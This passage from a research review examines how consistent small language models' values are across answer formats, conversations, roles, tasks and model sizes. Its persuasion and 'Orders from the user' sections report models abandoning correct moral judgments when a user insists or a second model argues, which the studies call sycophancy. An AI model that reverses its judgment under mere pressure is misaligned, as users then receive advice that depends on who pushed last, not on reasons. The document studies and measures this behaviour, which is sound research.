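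Röttger and colleagues then had Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. These prompts still told the models to take a clear side, so the main difference was the format. On 23 of the 62 propositions, Mistral-7B agreed in most of its multiple-choice answers but disagreed in most of its texts. GPT-3.5 did the same on 19. Rewording reversed Mistral-7B's position less often, on 14 propositions in the multiple-choice format and 10 in free text.

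No proposition went from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in the essays. This suggests that some of the reversals come from a general habit of agreeing with listed statements, or of disagreeing in essays, rather than from different political views. Both models' essays were more right-wing on economics and more libertarian than their multiple-choice answers, but the same habit could produce that shift, depending on which propositions a model had agreed with in multiple choice.

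*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, but acknowledges that fixed options miss much of what a model would say in its own words. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same political direction on different questionnaires. This is some evidence that the leanings are real, but the questionnaires may agree partly because they share a format.

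Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that resemble their intended use and limiting claims to the setting tested. For a model that gives written advice, this means testing free text. A fixed list of options may be more realistic for a calendar assistant, because the software often gives an agent only a few actions to choose from.

### Ten texts on the same question

Du and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two formats for small models. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten answers agreed. For fixed options, this share is 100% minus the flip rate, and for free text it is the stance consistency.

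| Model | PVQ40, fixed options | PVQ40, free text | INVP actions, fixed options | INVP, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 0% | 57.5% | 100% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% | 23% | 70.7% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 10% | 99.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5% | 38% | 73% | 41.8% |

On PVQ40, Mistral-7B falls from perfect consistency to the lowest score, while GLM4-9B rises from the lowest score to the highest. GLM4-9B improves partly because the coding puts some neighbouring ratings in the same stance class, so changes between them aren't counted.

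Mistral-7B's drop is harder to dismiss. Choosing from a list depends on a single token, but writing five sentences takes roughly a hundred random draws, and an unusual word early on can lead to a different conclusion. A model that always picks the same option from a list may therefore still give inconsistent written advice.

Still, requiring all ten texts to agree makes the models look more erratic than they are. If a model takes its usual stance equally often on every question, Mistral-7B's score of 10% means that about 79% of its texts take that stance, and the four INVP scores mean 92% to 95%. Two users who asked about a scenario like Tom's would usually get answers that take the same side.

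### Texts without a stance and errors by the judge

Some texts do not take a side. In one scenario, two parents disagree about whether to send their daughter to a preschool that emphasises the environment or one that emphasises science. The model restates what each parent believes without choosing. Du and colleagues report that texts without a stance typically repeat the prompt like this, especially on INVP, and rarely include an explicit refusal. They conclude that small models tend to avoid value questions.

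Avoidance is one possible explanation, but a length limit may instead have cut the texts short before they reached a verdict, since both printed examples break off mid-sentence. The prompt also required each text to start with "In my view", and neither example does, which suggests trouble following instructions.

The effect of these texts on the scores is hard to estimate because it depends on how they are distributed. If all ten answers to a question repeat the prompt, they fall into the same class and count as perfectly consistent. But if one text in twenty repeats the prompt at random and all the others take the same side, stance consistency falls to 60%. A small number of failed answers, spread over many questions, could therefore explain much of the inconsistency on INVP.

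Errors by the judge, DeepSeek-R1, also lower the scores. Its agreement with two other models does not rule out random mistakes on 5% of texts. At that rate, even a model that always took the same side would score only about 60%, barely above Mistral-7B's 57.7% on INVP. The real effect is probably smaller, since mistakes tend to cluster on questions with ambiguous texts. Judge errors cannot be the main reason Mistral-7B scored only 10% on PVQ40, because the judge would have to be wrong on about a fifth of all texts to produce a score that low.

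Röttger and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against human labels for 200 texts, whereas Du and colleagues compared theirs only with other models. GPT-4 was 99% accurate on texts from Mistral-7B and 100% on those from GPT-3.5. However, its task was easier, because most of the texts clearly disagreed with a single proposition.

The ten texts on a question had an average similarity in meaning of 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the model. Paraphrased questions scored 0.87 against the originals on the same measure. The texts differ more from each other than a question differs from its paraphrase, but they may still recommend the same thing.

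### Whether the texts match the choices

Ten texts can take the same stance and still contradict the option the model picks from a list, so Du and colleagues compared the majority stance of the texts with the original multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Match on PVQ40 | Match on INVP |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 10% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 59.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 63.3% |

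On PVQ40, GLM4-9B's texts matched its ratings on only 4 of the 40 items, fewer than if the texts had fallen into the four stance classes at random. A score below chance suggests a systematic difference between the formats more than erratic answers, and the formats have at least two such differences.

The two prompts use different questions. In the multiple-choice prompt, the model rates how much the person described is like it, while in the free-text prompt it gives its views "on this issue". Someone can approve of creativity without claiming to be creative. Also, a rating of 4, "somewhat like me", counts as neutral. The models rarely chose 6 from the list, but their texts tended to endorse the values strongly. A model that rated every item 4 and then wrote ten approving texts about each would have a match of 0%, although few readers would see a contradiction.

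The INVP figures are more informative, because both prompts ask the model to favour one of two actions. But a text that takes no side always counts as a mismatch, because the list had no neutral option. If most texts took no side in a fifth of the scenarios, Mistral-7B's match rate would rise from 68.5% to about 86% on the rest, and GLM4-9B's from 57.1% to about 71%. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the text or the choice from the list better reflects the model's preferences. Llama-3-8B's choices from the list partly reflect its bias towards the second option, so its texts may be the better guide.

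### Short and long answers

Individual answers might differ while the priorities behind them stay the same. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* tests this by comparing how a model prioritizes 301 values in short and long answers. It covers the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and OLMo-7B.

In the short format, the model only picks an action in each everyday dilemma. An algorithm designed to rate players in team games treats the values behind the chosen action as the winning team and updates each value's rating. In the long format, the model writes 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflect its most preferred values. GPT-4o then identifies the values in each argument. The earlier a value appears, the higher its score:

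preference for a value = −average of (position of its first argument / number of arguments)

If honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the fifth of ten in another, its positions are 0.2 and 0.5, and its score is −0.35.

The priorities in short and long answers correlated only weakly, and very weakly in base models. Alignment training, the further training that fits a model to human preferences, modestly strengthened the correlation. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B remained especially inconsistent. The study suggests that Mistral-7B did poorly because its alignment consisted only of instruction tuning, while the other models had also learned from comparisons between answers. That is possible, but one model is not enough to separate the effect of the training method from other differences between the model families.

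Priorities based on 10 and 20 arguments were fairly similar, but those based on 5 differed more from both. The models were also more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on 63 questions about social issues such as crime and automation, where alignment training did not reliably help. Results from short answers may therefore not apply to long ones, and results from everyday dilemmas may not apply to social issues.

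Part of the weak correlation may be measurement error. If two scores have reliabilities a and b (where 1 is perfect), the usual formula for the correlation one observes is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, even identical priorities would correlate at only 0.63. Many of the 301 values presumably appear in few dilemmas, so their scores are noisy. OLMo-7B's priorities also varied considerably between long answers to the same prompts, which may explain why its long and short answers matched so poorly. The other tuned models' repeated long answers agreed better, so noise in those answers is a less convincing explanation.

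### Stated values and chosen actions

On the original INVP questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose an action that served the value it had just chosen in 89.4% of cases, and the other three models did so in 98.3% to 99.5%. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the models act on their preferred values.

The test is too easy to support that conclusion, because the prompt tells the model to base its action on that value. A harder test has separate questions about values and actions.

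*Knowing But Not Doing* compared stated values with choices of action in ten large models and 47 people, so its results may not hold for small models. Both groups answered the PVQ40 questionnaire and then chose between actions in scenarios based on Reddit posts, with each action representing one of Schwartz's ten values. The importance of the ten values on the questionnaire correlated only 0.32 with how often the models chose them in the scenarios, compared with 0.41 for people. With only ten values, the difference between these correlations means little, and people clearly also show a gap between stated values and choices.

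The scenarios may also leave little room for personal values. The average choices of the models and the people correlated at 0.99, which suggests that the situations largely determined which values the choices favored. Someone who cares about adventure may still recommend the cautious option to a stranger with large debts. Prompt wording affected the large models' answers less in the scenarios than on PVQ40, with average variation of 2.5% against 9.3%. Scenarios therefore look like the better test for a developer who cares about decisions.

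Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, included two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 500 requests for advice, a model stated whether the advice should encourage each of Schwartz's values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote the advice in a separate task, and GPT-4.1 models identified the values in the text. The measure of agreement is the F1 score. For a single label, such as "encourage", it is:

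F1 = 2m / (2m + u)

Here m is the number of cases where both the statement and the advice have the label, and u is the number where only one of them has it. Rakshit and colleagues average the score over the three labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 and Qwen3-8B 0.44, compared with about 0.3 for random labels. GPT-4o, which is much larger, scored 0.45, about the same as the small models. Both small models scored about 0.04 lower when they reasoned in four steps before giving advice.

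These scores probably overstate the conflict between statements and advice. A value that the advice never mentions counts as neutral, so if a model's statements support five values but its advice has room for only two, the other three appear to conflict. The judge is also less reliable here than when it labels simple agreement or disagreement. Its agreement with human labels was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.8 between two people.

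Rakshit and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap with a second system that checks the text for missing or conflicting values and rewrites it. Rewriting the final advice helped more than correcting the reasoning. But the system uses the same judge that scores the results, so some improvement is unsurprising.

### Three models with one to three billion parameters

In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) tested much smaller models on 616 scenarios, which combine 56 of Schwartz's more specific values with 11 social topics. Lekkerkerker asked each model how far it agreed with a value in a given context, and separately asked it to choose one of six actions, ranging from strongly supporting the value to strongly opposing it. Lekkerkerker shuffled the options, ran each question three times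 and took the majority answer.

In a contradiction, the model agreed with the value but chose an action against it, or the reverse. Lekkerkerker reports the contradictions and the F1 score for the label "disagree". The other two columns follow from these figures and the formula above.

| Model | Agrees both times | Disagrees both times | Contradictions | F1 for "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 549 | 5 | 62 | 0.139 |
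| Llama 3.2-1B | 398 | 19 | 199 | 0.160 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 14 | 122 | 480 | 0.337 |

Qwen has the best F1 score and Gemma the worst, even though Qwen contradicts itself on 78% of the scenarios and Gemma on only 10%. This happens because this F1 score ignores cases where the model agrees both times, which make up most of Gemma's answers. Calculated for the label "agree", the scores would be 0.95 for Gemma, 0.80 for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen, reversing the ranking. Lekkerkerker notes that the measure penalises models that rarely disagree, and the plain count of contradictions is a better guide here.

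A low count doesn't prove that a model's values are settled either. Gemma agreed with nearly every value and nearly always chose a supportive action, but a habit of agreeing with everything would produce the same result. Qwen disagreed with the stated value in 599 of the 616 scenarios but then usually chose an action that supported it. Qwen seems unlikely to oppose almost all of the 56 values, which include social justice and loyalty. The question about values more likely triggered a habit of disagreeing. If so, Qwen's actions are better evidence of what it would recommend.

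Lekkerkerker also tried to reduce the contradictions by assigning the models moral profiles, such as high weight on care and low weight on loyalty. Of 64 profiles, 45 reduced the number of contradictions for Qwen, which had the most room for improvement, but only 16 did for Gemma and 13 for Llama. For Llama, 41 profiles brought stated values and actions closer together on the six-point scale, but most of these did not reduce the number of outright contradictions.

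## Earlier conversation, assigned roles and persuasion

Most of the tests so far put a value question in an empty conversation. In practice, other text usually comes first. A developer may have written instructions that the user never sees, and the user may already have asked for a joke or disputed an earlier answer. A model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier replies, so any of that text can shift the scores of the answer options, much as paraphrasing the question does.

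### A joke before the questionnaire

Kovač and colleagues tested how unrelated chats affect 21 models from six families. Two are versions of GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, and the others have between 1.3 billion and about 70 billion parameters.

In each chat, a second copy of the tested model plays a human chatbot user who replies in single sentences. The researchers write this user's first message, such as a request for a joke, and the two copies then exchange three messages. After that, the tested model rates one PVQ40 item. The researchers present each item separately after the same chat, so the model's other ratings are not in its context. The procedure covers five topics and 50 shuffled orders of the answer options.

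The table shows ipsative stability, the correlation between a model's rankings of the ten values after different chats, for models without an assigned role.

| Model | Parameters | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 46.7 billion | 0.84 |
| The same model at 4 bits | 46.7 billion | 0.82 |
| Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7 billion | 0.48 |
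| LLaMa-2-70B-chat | 70 billion | 0.47 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 0.18 |
| LLaMa-2-70B | 70 billion | 0.17 |

Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral-7B, was more stable than a LLaMa-2 chat model ten times its size, but its rank correlation of 0.62 is not very high. By the formula for rank correlation, a value typically moves about 2.5 places out of ten at 0.62, compared with 1.6 places at 0.84, 3 at 0.47 and about 4 if the rankings are unrelated. A value that Zephyr ranks third after a joke could therefore easily come fifth or sixth after a chat about chess.

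For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite two studies that followed people over time and found correlations of 0.66 between ages 10 and 12 and 0.59 between ages 20 and 28. They warn that the comparison favours the models, since growing up changes a person more than a new topic should change a chatbot. A model that scores below these figures, as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 does, is therefore clearly unstable, but a higher score doesn't establish human-level stability.

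Some of this instability comes from random sampling rather than the topic. The models apparently ran with their default sampling settings, so some values would have changed rank even if the chat had stayed the same. Correlating two runs of the same chat would show how much of the instability is due to sampling. Position bias could make a model look more stable than it is. If an item's options kept the same shuffled order after every topic, a biased model would repeat its ratings.

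Size alone does not explain the differences in stability. Larger Qwen models were more stable, but they had also trained on more text. Most LLaMa-2 models had low stability, whatever their size, and Mistral models of the same size differed greatly.

### Playing a character

Kovač and colleagues had the models play Tolkien characters and famous people, then measured rank-order stability, which is how well the characters keep their order on a value between chats on different topics. It was low for every model. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest stability, with 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Among the small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was the most stable, with 0.28 for the Tolkien characters. In studies of people, the same kind of correlation was higher even over several years, at 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from 20 to 28.

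Longer conversations made this worse. When the chat grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.16, nearly all of it in the first 35 messages. Its ipsative stability hardly changed, because each character kept a fairly steady ranking of values while all of them drifted towards one shared profile. Kovač and colleagues suspect the cause is tuning, which mostly trains models to be assistants. The test took 300,000 queries for each population and they ran it only on Mixtral, so it is unknown how fast a 7-billion-parameter model loses its characters.

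The study also had the characters decide how many coins to give a beggar, what to do with a lost bag, and how much of a schedule to devote to religion. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 reached a stability of 0.66 on religion, close to Qwen-72B's 0.68, though that task has only six questions. No model exceeded 0.16 on the lost bag. In the most stable models, characters who expressed more benevolence gave beggars more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3, so a character's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to its generosity.

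### How long a role lasts

Developers often assign a role once, in an instruction at the start. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that models drift significantly from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues observed this in LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. They tentatively suggest that the instruction carries less weight as the conversation grows. A 40-token instruction makes up 10% of a 400-token conversation but only 1% of a 4,000-token one. These shares are only a rough guide to the instruction's influence, because a model doesn't weigh all tokens equally.

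The topic of the earlier conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its default assistant manner from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns with GPT-5 playing the user, Qwen 3 32B stayed in the assistant range during coding and writing. It moved far out of that range when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware. Neither kind of conversation included an attempt to manipulate the model. Value questions probably come up more often in conversations about emotional problems than in coding, so a test that follows small talk about chess may underestimate the drift.

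In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found that a model can keep describing itself in line with its role after the role has begun to fade from its behaviour. They gave seven large models roles with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD traits. Each model then talked about its working day for 18 turns with a partner that only listened and asked simple questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a questionnaire about itself, and three of the seven models, acting as observers, rated the conversation without seeing the role. The questionnaire and the observer ratings both use a scale from 0 to 36.

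| Role | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The self-reports may be weaker evidence than they look, because the role description was still in the conversation and the model could draw on it for each answer. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues give two possible reasons for the observers' lower ratings besides a fading role: the conversation may have moved to subjects where the traits don't show, and the rating models may judge longer texts differently. The rating models agreed closely with five psychologists in a separate check on 20 single texts, but that check doesn't show whether they rate long conversations reliably.

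These self-reports were much more stable than Mixtral's characters. The models are newer and mostly much larger, and their instructions described the traits in detail, whereas Kovač and colleagues gave little more than a character's name. The study tested neither values nor small models, but it is still a reason not to rely on PVQ40 alone to check whether a small model has kept its role.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) generates a set of long dialogues and reuses them as the history before many different test questions, which takes less work than generating a new dialogue for each question. A developer could do this with a small model by putting the same 40-message chat before each INVP scenario.

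### The task in the background

The task a model is working on can also change its answers, even if nobody has assigned it a role. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. Each model reasoned for up to 768 tokens before it chose, and every pair of options appeared in both orders.

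In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual (democracy and life expectancy). For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of tasks. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the task changed preferences in 37% of comparisons, paraphrases in 10% and temperature in 5%. A test at the usual 5% threshold flags about 5% of comparisons even when nothing has changed, so temperature had no detectable effect. The test compares preferences over many runs, so single answers may still have varied more at higher temperatures.

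Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a video blog and a school essay have different audiences. But the audience shouldn't affect judgments about facts such as a country's life expectancy. The task still changed 31% of comparisons on the two factual traits, compared with 40% on the subjective ones.

In another experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including money, saved lives and more power for AI systems. Trhlik and colleagues gave each outcome a utility μ and a noise level σ. In the usual form of this model, the probability of preferring A to B is

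P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the gap into a probability, with a gap of zero giving 50%. The broad order of the outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Many individual outcomes still moved.

| Model | Country comparisons that shifted | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two tasks | Average move, in places out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
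| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 44% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 60% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35% | 70% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 2.6 |

The middle two columns count only statistically significant changes. By those counts, Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model, was the least sensitive to the task, and Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity grows with capability. The last column makes this doubtful, because the small model's outcomes moved about as far as Claude's and almost twice as far as those of Llama-3.3-70B. Fewer of its changes were significant, but that may be because its choices were noisier, which would make a real shift harder to detect.

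The ratios between utilities are some evidence that value judgments shift between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues treat μ_A/μ_B as an exchange rate, such as how much money is worth one life, and divide its largest value across the five tasks by its smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, this gave 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.68 for Claude and 2.47 on average. These figures overstate the shifts somewhat, because noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, and because the exchange rate is very sensitive when μ_B is close to zero. If μ_A stays at 1 while μ_B falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exchange rate doubles although the utilities have hardly changed.

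Asking a question without a task does not give a neutral baseline either. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, rankings without a task were the second most unusual, after those for Reddit posts. PVQ40 and INVP results from an empty conversation therefore describe only that setting, and a model may express somewhat different priorities when it drafts emails.

### Nine rounds of argument

Du and colleagues test whether a model can be persuaded to change its answer. A second copy of the model receives the question, the options and the first copy's answer, then argues for a different option for up to nine rounds. On INVP, persuasion counts as successful only if the first copy changes its choice of action.

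Models tended either to keep their answer throughout or to change it after the first argument. Llama-3-8B changed its action in 91.9% of the INVP scenarios after one round, while Mistral-7B most often kept its action to the end. On PVQ40, by contrast, Llama-3-8B was the only model that did not tend to change its rating after the first round, and Mistral-7B tended to change its rating, as the others did. None of these models is therefore hard to persuade in general.

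The persuader's arguments were not very good. In one sample conversation, GLM4-9B recommended the talk with Tom ten times in a row, while the persuader kept repeating that clear rules and immediate consequences work better. In the third round, the persuader mixed up the options and praised the talk by name while describing the ban. It later suggested combining both, which was not an available answer. GLM4-9B's resistance to these arguments does not show that it would resist a capable persuader.

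### Changes that are not persuasion

Some answers would have changed without any argument. The first answer and the nine revised ones make ten, the same number as in Du and colleagues' repetition test. If the arguments had no effect and every answer were an independent draw, the share of questions with a changed answer after nine rounds would equal the flip rate. The flip rate is only a rough baseline, though, because a model that can see its earlier answers may be more inclined to repeat them.

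GLM4-9B had a flip rate of 100% on PVQ40, so it could appear to be persuaded on all 40 items even if the arguments had no effect. Mistral-7B's flip rate there was 0%, so its changes after one round must be due to the added text. Chance also cannot explain Llama-3-8B's result on INVP, where it changed 91.9% of its answers, nearly always taking the persuader's side. Its flip rate of 29.3% for actions implies that asking again once would change roughly 7% to 15% of its answers, depending on whether the instability is spread evenly or confined to a few scenarios. Choosing between the two sides at random after each argument would change only half.

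Persuasion looks easier on PVQ40 than on INVP because even a one-point move on PVQ40 counts as a change, while a change on INVP means switching to the opposite action. A fairer comparison would count a PVQ40 rating as changed only if it crossed from one half of the scale to the other.

Format errors distort the results for Qwen2.5-7B. On 17 of the 40 PVQ40 items (42.5%), persuasion never began because the model's first reply broke the required format. Some replies lacked part of the sentence, used Chinese punctuation or switched language. Du and colleagues' chart puts these failures at "round 0" on a curve of changed answers, where a reader could mistake them for successful persuasion. Counting them as unchanged would also be misleading, because it would make the model look steadier than it was. The best solution is to leave them out and report the share of the other 23 items on which the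 answer changed.

The test also has no control message, such as "Please answer again". Some models might have changed nearly as many answers after that message as after the persuader's, perhaps because they treated the request as a sign of an error.

### Orders from the user

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing pressure without argument. The study tested 23 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 2,566 picture-description pairs. Each model judged whether the behaviour shown was morally wrong. If it judged correctly, the user said the answer was incorrect and told it to give the opposite one, for up to five rounds. The temperature was 0, so random sampling cannot explain the changes in judgment.

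| Family | Share of judgments that changed, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion: 71%; 7 billion: 77%; 32 billion: 88% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion: 81%; 4 billion: 60%; 8 billion: 56%; 30 billion: 70% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion: 78%; 12 billion: 72%; 27 billion: 90% |
| InternVL3 | 2 billion: 50%; 8 billion: 26%; 14 billion: 25%; 38 billion: 14% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 billion: 69%; 8 billion: 35%; 14 billion: 31%; 38 billion: 17% |
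| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion: 91%; 13 billion: 71% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion: 96%; 13 billion: 65%; 34 billion: 17% |

The largest Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models gave way more often than the smaller models in their families, while the larger InternVL and LLaVA models gave way much less often than the smaller ones. How each family was trained seems to matter more than size. A developer who finds a small model too compliant cannot assume that a larger one from the same family will be less so.

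Liu and colleagues attribute the higher figures for some larger models to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. But their follow-up message contains the order "You must answer that it is not morally wrong" (or the reverse), and an answer that obeys this order may be weak evidence of how the model would judge the case without it. Larger models are often better at following instructions, which could explain the rise in the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families. A message such as "I disagree" would separate the two explanations better. Most of the changes came in the first two rounds, so repetition added little.

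The study also tested whether reasons would change the models' judgments. Another model invented a time, place or culture in which the opposite judgment would be right, and the researchers added this background to the question. On average, the backgrounds changed 43% of judgments, compared with 59% for the orders. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 38% of its judgments in response to the backgrounds and 77% in response to the orders, whereas InternVL3-8B changed more in response to the backgrounds (54%) than the orders (26%). Liu and colleagues count both kinds of change as failures, but InternVL3-8B's behaviour seems more defensible than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, because it had no way to detect that the backgrounds were invented. Some backgrounds could also make a real moral difference, since they were written to justify the opposite judgment.

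Across all the kinds of manipulation in the study, asking a model to review its answer against its ethical guidelines restored an average of 38% of the altered judgments, and reminding it to follow its safety policies restored 22%.

### Telling reasons from pressure

A model is right to change its answer when an argument supplies a relevant fact, such as Tom's history of breaking agreements about his games. But if a model gives in to every argument, its advice depends on who is arguing. Du and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a model that weighs arguments from one that gives in to any challenge, because both change their answers.

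A better test would send different messages after the same first answer. The invented figures below show how often three simple models might then switch from the talk to the ban.

| Message after the first answer | Weighs reasons | Gives way to any challenge | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please answer again" | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| "You are wrong" | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| An irrelevant argument for the ban | 10% | 90% | 0% |
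| Tom has already broken three agreements | 70% | 90% | 0% |

The useful measure is the difference between the last two rows, which is 60 points for the model that weighs reasons and zero for the others. "Please answer again" is the baseline for random changes and for the effect of being asked twice.

People would have to rate the arguments beforehand, without knowing how any model responded to them, because otherwise they might call an argument good just because it persuaded a model. The good and bad arguments should also be about equally long and equally confident, so that a model cannot tell them apart by style. Since some value questions have no best answer, raters should judge whether an argument is relevant and accurate, not whether its conclusion is correct.

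The test should also present an argument for each option in turn. A model that already leans towards the ban will accept even a poor argument for it, so what looks like being easily persuaded may just be agreement. Presenting the same two arguments in both orders would show whether a model gives whichever answer was argued for last. If Tom's parents shared an assistant like that, whether he kept his games would depend on which parent wrote the final message.

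## Model size, training and reasoning mode

All four models that Du and colleagues tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their study cannot show whether the answers were unstable because the models were small. Testing that would require asking the same questions of models of different sizes, preferably ones that are alike in every other way. Such models are hard to find, because developers usually change the training data and methods along with the size.

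### Political statements

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to isolating the effect of model size in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They had six models take a side for or against 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications help voters find the party nearest to their own views. Three of the models were chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which differ mainly in size.

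Each model answered every prompt 30 times. Ceron and colleagues counted a stance as reliable only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers contained neither 45% nor 55%. A model therefore had to take the same side in roughly 22 of the 30 runs. This test is far more lenient than the flip rate, since a model that takes its usual side 90% of the time will nearly always pass. Llama-2-70B gave a reliable answer to more than 80% of the statements, and Mistral-7B to about 40%.

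The researchers also reworded the statements, negated them and varied the instructions. Six students answered a sample of 50 statements for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Agreement after a paraphrase | Agreement after negation | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.52 | −0.11 | 35.9% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.60 | −0.10 | 57.3% |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 0.66 | −0.27 | 66.9% |
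| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.63 | −0.36 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not published | 0.65 | −0.30 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 0.89 | −0.36 | 74.8% |
| Students | – | 0.90 | −0.69 | – |

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 1 when answers are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a model that supports half of the statements, a score of 0.52 means that 76% of its answers stay the same after a paraphrase, and 0.89 means about 94% do. Negating a statement should reverse the answer, so lower scores are better there and −1 is ideal.

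Within the Llama 2 family, agreement after a paraphrase rises at each step in size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, which is good evidence that size helps. But the share of statements that got the same answer under all six instructions was 21 percentage points higher for Mistral-7B than for Llama 2 7B, a larger difference than between the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. A developer choosing between small models may therefore gain more from picking the right family than the larger version.

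The results for negation are worse. The two smallest models' answers to a statement and to its negation were almost unrelated, and neither model did better than random answers. If a model supports both a tax and not having the tax, its steady answers to paraphrases may reflect the topic or a habit of agreeing rather than the policy itself. Even Llama-2-70B, which matched the students on paraphrases, was far behind them on negation.

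### Preferences that form an order

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models had more decisive preferences, with fewer cycles.

In a cycle, a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a, b and c are the probabilities of those three choices, and the model makes each choice independently, the chance of a cycle in either direction is:

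P(cycle) = abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had a less than 1% probability of producing a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Greater decisiveness alone could explain much of this drop. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, but chooses x over y and y over z only 70% of the time each, and x over z 80% of the time. The chance of a cycle is 17%. If those probabilities rise to 95%, 95% and 99%, the chance falls to about 1%, although the ranking has not changed. Cycles in a small model's choices may therefore reflect weak preferences rather than contradictory ones.

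The method also hides position bias. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option looks exactly indifferent and gets the same 25% as a coin toss. Order and labels often strongly influence small models, so some of their apparent incoherence could come from this bias.

The chart of cycles compares models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rather than by their number of parameters. A new small model can outscore an older, larger one. If coherence depends on capability, small models should become more coherent as they improve, even without getting bigger.

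### Very large models still vary

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a simple rule. It draws on more than two million responses from models with 1 billion to almost 700 billion parameters. Its questionnaires use a five-point scale and measure personality traits such as extraversion and narcissism, not values.

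In the main experiment, each model answered 71 items one after another in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this with 250 random orders of the items. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, so any changes in an item's rating came almost entirely from differences in the questions and answers before it.

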